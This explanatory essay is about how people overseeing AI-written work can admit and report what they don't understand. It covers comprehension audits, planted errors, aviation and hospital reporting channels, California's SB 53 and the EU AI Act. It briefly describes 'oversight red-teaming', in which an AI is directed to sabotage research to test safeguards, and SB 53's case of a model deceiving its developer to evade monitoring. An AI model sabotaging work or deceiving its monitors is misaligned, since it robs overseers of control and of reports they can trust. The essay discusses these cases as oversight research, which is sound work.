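Colleagues may discount an objection if they know someone was required to make it. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, found that groups produced more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with someone playing devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model play devil's advocate against another AI system's recommendation, and reported that this could help groups rely on that system more appropriately. Neither experiment recorded whether group members said so when they did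 not understand something.

An objector who can't follow a statistical model can't argue that it is wrong, and may complain about the formatting instead. It might work better to appoint someone to find the part of the output that the group could explain least well and ask the author to go through it. Teams could rotate the job so that no one gets a reputation for being slow.

### Written statements of what the reviewer did not follow

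Most approval forms record only that somebody approved. A form could instead have two required boxes, one for what the reviewer understood and one for what she didn't. She might write, "I followed the tax calculation but not why the script retries a failed payment three times." The author would have to answer before the change went through.

A review form that requires every reviewer to report what they don't understand would probably help, because no reviewer would have to single themselves out by admitting it. If the form also asks how the change works, writing the answer may expose gaps that the reviewer hadn't noticed, as it did for people who tried to explain how zips and can openers work.

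But a reviewer in a hurry can write "all clear" repeatedly, or ask a model to write the statement. Wu's experiment, in which people wrote fluent reasons for choices they had not made, suggests that a manager could not easily tell a thoughtful statement from an empty one. Reviewers who expect blame for failures also have reason not to put their doubts in writing.

There is no evidence yet that such statements work in AI review, but a company could test this cheaply. It would randomly assign half of its AI-written changes to the new review form and half to the old one, plant a few errors in each group, and count the questions asked, the planted errors caught and the time spent. If the statements are useful, reviewers using the new form should ask more questions about the faulty changes in particular.

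### Planted errors and quick feedback

Airport security software adds fictional weapons to some X-ray images of bags and then shows screeners whether they spotted them. An employer could similarly plant errors in AI-written reports or code and tell reviewers whether they caught them, as long as someone removed the planted errors before anyone used the work.

Researchers often plant errors to measure how well people review, as in the experiments by Wiles and colleagues and by Dissanayake and colleagues, but this does not show that a permanent programme of planting errors makes reviewers more inquisitive. The most relevant evidence is that participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed more silent defects after feedback on their first round, though practice may explain the improvement.

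In March 2026, gentic.news' *Wharton Study Finds 'AI Writes, Humans Review' Model Failing* (2026) claimed that research at the Wharton business school had found that having AI write and humans review was breaking down in real businesses. The article, which the site labels as AI-generated, names no paper. Smith (2026), in *Wharton Study*, published on the same site a day earlier, applies the same phrase to figures from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a 2026 paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave. That paper's 1,372 participants answered short reasoning puzzles, designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong, and could consult an AI assistant that was also sometimes wrong. The paper did not study business documents or the people who review them.

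The paper can't show that review is failing in companies, but one of its experiments tested a way to make people question AI advice more often. Half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%. Participants still accepted more than half of it. Because the bonus and the feedback came together, the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

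Feedback like this is rare in ordinary review, where a reviewer may learn of a missed error months later or never. Planting errors supplies it quickly, but only for the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Ranking individuals on a few planted errors would also be unfair. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 has a measured rate of 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

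Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal from Chan and colleagues (2026), "oversight red-teaming", which tests the whole system of oversight. A company directs an AI system to sabotage research, for example by interfering with experiments, and checks whether its safeguards catch the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the proposal emphasises automated safeguards over what the people involved understand. To learn whether reviewers ask questions, a company could plant correct passages that are impossible to follow without further information and count how many reviewers ask about them.

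### An oral examination for the people responsible

The comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues propose goes further than any of these practices because it tests understanding directly. They designed it for companies building the most advanced AI, where models write much of the code for the next model. Lin and colleagues (2026) had already suggested periodically checking what people understand without AI help. The audit also requires work that nobody can explain to stop until somebody can explain it.

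Auditors examine a "contribution", which could be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. It may consist of hundreds of separate code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, regardless of how much AI did.

The auditors should preferably come from outside the company and have enough technical training to do the work themselves. They spend time learning the company's systems, follow its projects and choose what to examine within a fixed budget. They can pick a contribution because it is important, the team hasn't been audited recently, or there are signs that nobody read the code. They should also choose some contributions at random to track results over time.

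The auditors prepare without telling the contributors, and then call a meeting at short notice. If the company doesn't hold the meeting in time, the contribution is paused. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Contributors explain what their work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use software, including AI, to find and display the work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the contribution, because the audit concerns what they understood when they approved it.

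No single person has to understand everything. For each important aspect, at least one contributor must be able to answer. The required depth also varies:

| Required understanding | Aspects of the work |
|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, the process the team followed |
| Good familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results |
| No more than the field in general has | Why the trained model behaves as it does |

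The last row addresses the objection that nobody fully understands these models. An engineer can explain a training program without being able to say why the resulting model is good at chess.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the examination with two invented cases, which they drafted with an AI model and edited. In one, a team has built software that runs many experiments and automatically passes the best-scoring model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and colleagues reviewed every change. The lead explains the design well. When the auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the lead says the software leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague opens the code and finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A broken run could therefore have won, nobody knows whether one has, and the team fails the examination.

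In the other case, an engineer saw a test score swing by six points, ran the test again and reported the second result. The engineer can name three possible causes, admits not knowing which was right, and concedes that there was no good reason to exclude the first run. The audit grades understanding separately from correctness, so this earns a pass with recommendations. The analysis was poor, but the engineer understands what was done and what remains unknown.

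### Grades and consequences

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills a gap by a deadline, or fail. One critical gap is enough to fail. The company must then pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, including internal release, until the auditors confirm that the team has filled the gap. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. Contributors can appeal to a review board, which should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting so that contributors don't gain time to study.

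These consequences apply only to the work, so a poor answer cannot lead to discipline or affect anyone's performance review. Auditors repeat answers back to check their understanding, and make allowances for nerves, disability and speaking a second language. When an expert leaves, the people who keep building on important work have a set period to learn it, for which Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months.

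Expecting an audit might lead developers to ask questions long before it takes place. The students and programmers in several of the coding experiments did not know that a comprehension test would follow, so they had little reason to ask the model how its code worked. A developer who may have to explain the code next month without the model's help has more reason to ask. Bodkin and colleagues expect this effect and cite the research on accountability to support it.

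That research makes the blameless treatment harder to judge. People checked more when they felt answerable for their decisions, but the scheme protects individuals from the usual consequences of a bad answer. It may still work, since most people would hate to stop their colleagues' release because they couldn't explain their own code. Harsher treatment would give them more reason to learn the work, but also to bluff.

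### How many audits?

The number of audits needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose a share f of all contributions would fail an audit. One contribution chosen at random passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance p of finding at least one failure is therefore:

p = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

If 25% of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding at least one, n is ln(0.01) / ln(0.75), or just over 16. They can't do a fraction of an audit, so they need 17. Bodkin and colleagues give these figures:

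| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 audits | 90 audits |
| 10% | 7 audits | 22 audits | 44 audits |
| 25% | 3 audits | 9 audits | 17 audits |

The formula holds only if auditors choose contributions at random and recognise every failure. If 25% of contributions deserve to fail but the auditors notice only half of those, 12.5% fail in practice. The auditors then need 35 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, about twice as many as if they recognised every failure. They may find a failure sooner by choosing suspicious contributions, but the results are then weak evidence about the company's other work.

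Finding one failure also doesn't show how common failures are. Even if all 17 contributions pass, the true failure rate could be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. Bodkin and colleagues treat a single failure as a reason to look more closely, and 17 audits can't support much more than that.

### Objections to the audits

Auditors might do a superficial job because they lack expertise, access or time. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the scheme requires qualified auditors with deep access, and that short notice makes it hard for contributors to cram. Follow-up questions help too, as in the case of the unfinished run. But auditors may depend on the company for income or for access to its models. The strongest protection Bodkin and colleagues offer is a legal requirement for outside audits in which the company can't choose its auditor.

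A second worry is that engineers will be scapegoated for systems they could not understand or control. The reply is that contributors are supposed to understand what they build, that the standard doesn't cover what nobody in the field can explain, and that responsibility is collective. This addresses formal blame better than informal blame, because if a release stops when one person can't answer a question, the people in the room will remember who it was.

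Competition may be the hardest problem, because a company competing with its rivals has a reason to weaken any audit that can delay a release. Bodkin and colleagues answer that independent auditors and published results would make audits harder to weaken, and that company leaders have their own reasons to fear losing track of their systems. They argue that rules binding every competitor would help most. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Neither company has agreed to let those evaluators test what its staff understand.

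No company has tried the scheme, and the proposal describes its grading standards as immature. The proposed trial would include at least 22 audits over about three months, with no binding consequences. It would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the work of giving auditors access and training. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately, and the trial would meet its goal for consistent grading if they agreed at least 90% of the time.

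However, two auditors can agree and both be wrong. If nearly every team passed, either the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that their trial could not determine which. One remedy would be to give a few volunteers an hour to read the documentation for contributions they had never worked on, then have them examined by auditors who had not been told. If the volunteers passed, that would show the audit was too easy.

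## Channels for raising doubts with other people

Asking a model about its work won't settle every doubt. A supervisor who can't tell whether an agent's plan would overwrite a company's only good backup may need a colleague, a manager or an official at an outside body who knows the backups or has the authority to stop the job. Pilots and hospital staff have faced similar problems for decades, so most of the evidence comes from them. The rules for AI are new and mostly concern serious dangers and breaches of the law.

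### What the designer of a channel decides

People can raise doubts under their own names, anonymously, or in confidence, meaning the recipient knows who they are but tells nobody else. Anonymity protects an employee who accuses her manager, but it suits questions less well. The recipient often has to ask the sender which part they didn't follow, and in a team of four, a message such as "I can't see why this training run dropped the March data" reveals who wrote it.

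It also matters whom the overseer tells. A manager can delay a release immediately but also writes the overseer's performance review. A regulator has no say over the overseer's promotion but may need weeks to learn what the system does. A specialist on another team may understand the doubt at once but have no power to stop anything.

The channel's designer also decides whether work stops while the doubt is open, whether the sender is told the outcome, and whether a question counts as a valid report. A reviewer who doesn't know whether anything is wrong can't honestly complete a form that asks "What is the fault?", but she can complete one that asks what she didn't understand and what could go wrong because of it.

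### How American pilots came to report

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance and descended too early. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United Airlines had a similar incident two months earlier but shared the warning only within the company.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their certificates, so pilots who reported their mistakes to it were telling the agency that might punish them.

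In April 1976, NASA, which has no such power, began receiving the reports under a new name, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). At first, about 400 arrived each month. The FAA's deputy head had also insisted on strong immunity for reporters, so this history doesn't show how much changing the recipient achieved by itself.

Two analysts read each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter to clear something up, which would be difficult if reports were anonymous. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter, sends back the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it, and destroys the original.

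The returned strip is valuable because it proves that the pilot reported. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA had found no violation by the same person in the previous five years
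- the person reported within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, NASA forwards reports of accidents to the national accident investigators, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice.

Pilots don't have to prove a fault to file a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It accepts reports of any unsafe condition, even if nobody broke a rule, according to the Transportation Research Board. NASA lists confusing procedures among the hazards that can lead to an alert, a message to whoever can fix the problem. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to repaint and enlarge an X on a stretch of pavement. The markings already met official standards but were hard to make out in bad weather.

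NASA can't order anyone to fix a reported problem. Once it has removed the name from a report, it also can't tell the reporter what came of it. Instead, it publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from reports, so pilots learn that somebody reads them.

### What two million reports can show

By the end of 2023, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. Fewer than a fifth of reports enter its public database. The others may still be useful, since several may describe the same event, and analysts sort them all into broad categories.

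The reports are good for identifying hazards for further study, but the FAA warns against using them to measure trends or how common different problems are. Nobody investigates most of them, and people in some parts of aviation are more willing to report than others. Reporters can also be mistaken, and even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence.

Report counts can mislead. Suppose 1,000 confusing events happen in a year and people report 10% of them, which produces 100 reports. If half as many events happen the next year, but people trust the channel more and report 40% of them, the count doubles to 200. Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, so we can infer little from the drop about whether each flight became safer.

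A company that counts the doubts staff report about AI outputs would have the same difficulty. If the number rises after it introduces a new model, the outputs may have become more confusing, or staff may have become more willing to report doubts. Reading the reports would be more useful than counting them.

### Repeating a concern, then acting

People file ASRS reports after the event, but airlines and hospitals also teach staff what to do while a mistake is still happening. One method is the graded challenge, in which a person states a concern more forcefully each time someone ignores it. Under the two-challenge rule, a co-pilot who has raised a danger twice without a proper response takes the controls. A hospital nurse in the same position takes stronger action or goes to someone more senior.

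The rule settles in advance how long a junior person should go on being polite. It also makes the last step less personal, because a co-pilot who takes over is following a procedure that the captain learned too. The first step can simply be a question:

| Step | In a cockpit | With an AI agent about to replace a company's backups |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Did you mean to go below 2,000 feet?" | "Which copy survives if this fails?" |
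| Repeat, and name the danger | "We're below the safe height and need to climb." | "If none does, we could lose every customer record." |
| Act | Take the controls and climb | Stop the agent and call whoever is responsible for the backups |

### Whether training changes what people do

Medical researchers generally count asking questions as speaking up. *Adaptation and validation of a Korean version*, which tests a questionnaire for hospital staff, defines speaking up to include asking questions, expressing opinions and exchanging information.

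Measuring whether people speak up is difficult. Many of the studies listed in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* surveyed staff once about their behaviour, experiences or intentions. A nurse may sincerely tick "I would challenge a surgeon" and then say nothing in the operating theatre. One exception on the list, by Lemke and colleagues (2021), observed 49 anaesthesia staff during simulations.

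*Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014) reviewed the research and concluded that training can improve speaking up. It also found that speaking up depends on how clear the clinical situation is. This matters for AI overseers because a person who hasn't understood an output is nearly always in an ambiguous situation. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) still described a shortage of research on ways to improve psychological safety and related behaviour in healthcare.

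Two simulation studies that observed behaviour had different results on whether training leads people to speak up more. In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (2009), Pian-Smith and colleagues gave trainee anaesthetists a simulated case, taught them the rule and then gave them another case. The trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively the second time, though practice may explain some of the gain. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), Raemer and colleagues randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to attend a 50-minute workshop either before or after a simulated operation. Those who attended before the operation did not speak up significantly more than those who attended after it.

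The second study is the better test because it had a comparison group. One short workshop may be too little to change experienced doctors' habits, so the study doesn't show that all training fails. But an employer shouldn't assume that staff who feel more confident after a course will stop a release.

Researchers can measure intentions and behaviour in the same people. In *U Can't Touch This*, Schmutz, Grande and Sax (2022) designed a study in which anaesthesia teams treated a manikin twice while a doctor, who was in on the experiment, deliberately broke minor hygiene rules. Between rounds, one group learned about hygiene. The other learned the same facts, reflected on what stopped them from speaking up, and practised a simple script for doing it. Any extra speaking up in that group would come from the behavioural training, not from knowing the rules better. An AI company could copy the design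 by teaching all its reviewers about a model's weaknesses, teaching half of them how to hold a change, and planting a passage that nobody could follow.

### From the cockpit to AI work

Several features of these systems should carry over to AI oversight. Overseers could report doubts to someone who can ask them follow-up questions but doesn't write their appraisals. They could have permission to report confusion as well as faults, and an output could go on hold if a question about it is still unanswered by a fixed point.

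The last step of a graded challenge, intervening, may be easier with AI than in aviation, because a reviewer can usually pause an agent but a co-pilot can't pause an aircraft in mid-air. A reviewer can also hold back code she couldn't have written herself, whereas a co-pilot who takes over must know how to fly. The earlier steps may be harder. If the model is the only other party present, it will answer at once, and its answer may be fluent but wrong. An employer could rule that a model's explanation resolves a challenge only if the reviewer has checked it, for example by running a test.

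Harm from AI work may also appear long after the approval. A reviewer might discover in June that she never understood a pricing rule she approved in March. She needs a way to report this too, and the ASRS promise of leniency for people who promptly report their own mistakes is a good model. But a company that copied the FAA's conditions word for word would exclude her, because they don't cover a lack of competence, and "I approved something I didn't understand" can sound like an admission of incompetence.

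Doubts about AI outputs are also much more frequent than unsafe events on flights. In the worked example near the start, a reviewer did not understand 300 of 1,000 outputs. A central office that investigated all 300 would soon fall behind, so most doubts should go to a nearby colleague. The formal channel could take doubts that nobody nearby can answer, that recur, or that someone has dismissed.

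A formal channel can also take the place of speaking directly. *South Korean Nurses' Experiences of Speaking up for Patient Safety* found that nurses mainly raised concerns through the official reporting system rather than with the person concerned. A report may prevent later mistakes, but it does little to stop one that is about to happen, such as a patient being given the wrong drug.

### California's channel for catastrophic risks

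AI developers had some internal channels before any law required them. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy. California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to provide such a channel.

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, identified only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both thresholds in January 2026, though others have probably joined it since.

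These large developers must let certain employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the AI provisions of the law. The text published by FindLaw requires the company to update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. Every quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

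ASRS doesn't send reporters a monthly update like this one. To send it without learning the reporter's name, a company needs software that lets her receive messages anonymously. The company could use the same software to ask her follow-up questions, which would remove one of the main drawbacks of anonymity.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. An engineer who can't explain a model's odd behavior during an evaluation will rarely be able to say that the behavior poses such a risk.

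The law also has different tests for using the channel and for protection against retaliation. For an employee who qualifies to use it, LawAI's reading works out as follows:

| What she has | Right to use the anonymous channel | SB 53 protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable cause to believe that there is such a danger or breach | Yes | Yes |
| A good-faith belief without reasonable cause | Yes | No |
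| A result she doesn't understand, and no belief either way | No | No |

In the middle case, anonymity is an employee's only protection under SB 53. If a manager works out who sent the report and punishes her, she has no claim under this part of the law. An employee with reasonable cause, by contrast, can sue and ask for a court order. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. However, the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation.

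The protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a category that courts may have to define. It does not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. It also would not cover raters who work for outsourcing companies and score a chatbot's answers. California law does protect any employee who reports to the government what she reasonably believes is a breach of the law, including SB 53.

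The developer itself must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These are mostly events that have already done harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this greatly increases catastrophic risk. LawAI criticises the law for not protecting people who warn that a critical safety incident might happen.

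Whoever receives a report also has to understand it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* points out that an official who hears that a model has evaded its developer's control must work out what that means and test whether it is true. Without AI expertise, the official could be at least as confused as the employee who made the report. California's Attorney General has announced plans to hire an AI expert.

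### What EU law requires of overseers and their employers

The European Union's AI Act classes some software used in ordinary work as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. Article 14 covers how companies design these systems, and Article 26 covers the organisations that use them, which the Act calls deployers.

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

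- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output, in any particular situation
- interrupt it safely, for example with a stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems let overseers disregard an output, even without proof that it is wrong. A recruiter could set aside a ranking that put an applicant last simply because she can't see why the software produced it. But the article covers what the system must make possible, and doesn't stop her manager from complaining that she overrides it too often.

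Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a remote biometric identification, such as a face matched in a crowd, before the deployer acts on it. Because they check separately, neither can mistake the other's silence for a sign that they understand the match. The requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

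The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The July 2026 text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, keeps that wording. The article doesn't define support, but it could reasonably include someone to ask.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may create a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must notify the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

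"Reason to consider" is a lower standard than proof. One recruiter's puzzlement over one ranking probably wouldn't meet it, but it might be met if ten recruiters were puzzled by how the system ranked older applicants and somebody collected their doubts in one place. A deployer might prefer not to collect them, because a written record could oblige it to stop using the system. The duty also belongs to the organisation, so if an overseer tells her manager and the manager does nothing, Article 26 gives her no further step to take.

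Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Without logs, it may be impossible to answer questions about an old decision, and some harm takes longer than six months to appear.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to these dates:

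| High-risk systems | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products or their safety components under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duties generally do not apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. The same regulation weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy, which already applies. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

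People who report breaches of the Act can rely on the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive. It covers contractors as well as employees and, as LawAI notes, it also covers family members, which SB 53 does not. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they can report a reasonable suspicion. Whoever receives a report normally has seven days to acknowledge it and three months to give feedback. In November 2025, the European Commission opened a confidential online tool for reporting suspected breaches to its AI Office. But until December 2027, a bank whose staff can't interpret a credit-scoring system isn't breaching Article 26, so the staff have no breach of that article to report.

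### When all she has is a question

None of these laws clearly protects an overseer who says only "I don't understand this." California's law and the EU directive protect people who suspect something serious or unlawful. Article 14 comes closest to helping her, because it would let her set the output aside without finding a fault. Someone could argue that an overseer whose employer punishes her for setting an output aside lacks the "authority" that Article 26 requires, but no court has had reason to decide this.

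Employers can also set their own rules for raising doubts. A comprehension audit would protect staff from discipline for poor answers, but the auditors choose what to examine, so a reviewer couldn't use it to raise her own doubt. A rule letting anyone hold an AI-written change for one working day by writing down what they don't understand might do more, provided that managers may not count holds against them. Staff would have to trust that managers would follow this rule. In a survey for Writer, a company that sells AI software, 90% of executives thought employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI, but three in ten employees said they did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour (HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work*).

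### Delays, false alarms and unanswered reports

Letting anyone stop the work can cause substantial delays. If each doubt holds a change for one working day, and one doubt in ten exposes an error, the company accepts ten days of delay, spread over ten changes, for each error it finds. It can reduce the delay by treating reversible and irreversible changes differently. A new web page layout can go to a few customers while someone answers the question, but an email to every customer or the deletion of a database has to wait.

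If every doubt stops the work, people will keep small doubts to themselves. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) separates urgent alerts from notices for information, and an AI review channel could have separate buttons for "please explain" and "please stop". A reviewer could ask for explanations several times a day without angering anyone, and her colleagues would take her requests to stop more seriously because she rarely made them.

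Leaving doubts unanswered can do as much damage as raising too many alarms. Suppose reviewers send 100 questions a month to a specialist who can answer 60. After six months, 240 are unanswered, and a new question waits four months for an answer. By then the company has used the output and the reviewer has learned not to bother asking. The number of questions falls, the backlog shrinks, and a manager who watches only the totals may conclude that the AI's work has become easier to follow.

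ASRS avoids this partly by sorting. It received about 408 reports per working day in 2023, and analysts read each one quickly before choosing which to study in depth. An AI company could sort doubts the same way and publish one answer to a question that many people have asked. It could also report each month how many doubts arrived, how long senders typically waited for an answer and which outputs changed as a result. People who see that a colleague's question led to a correction have a reason to send their own.
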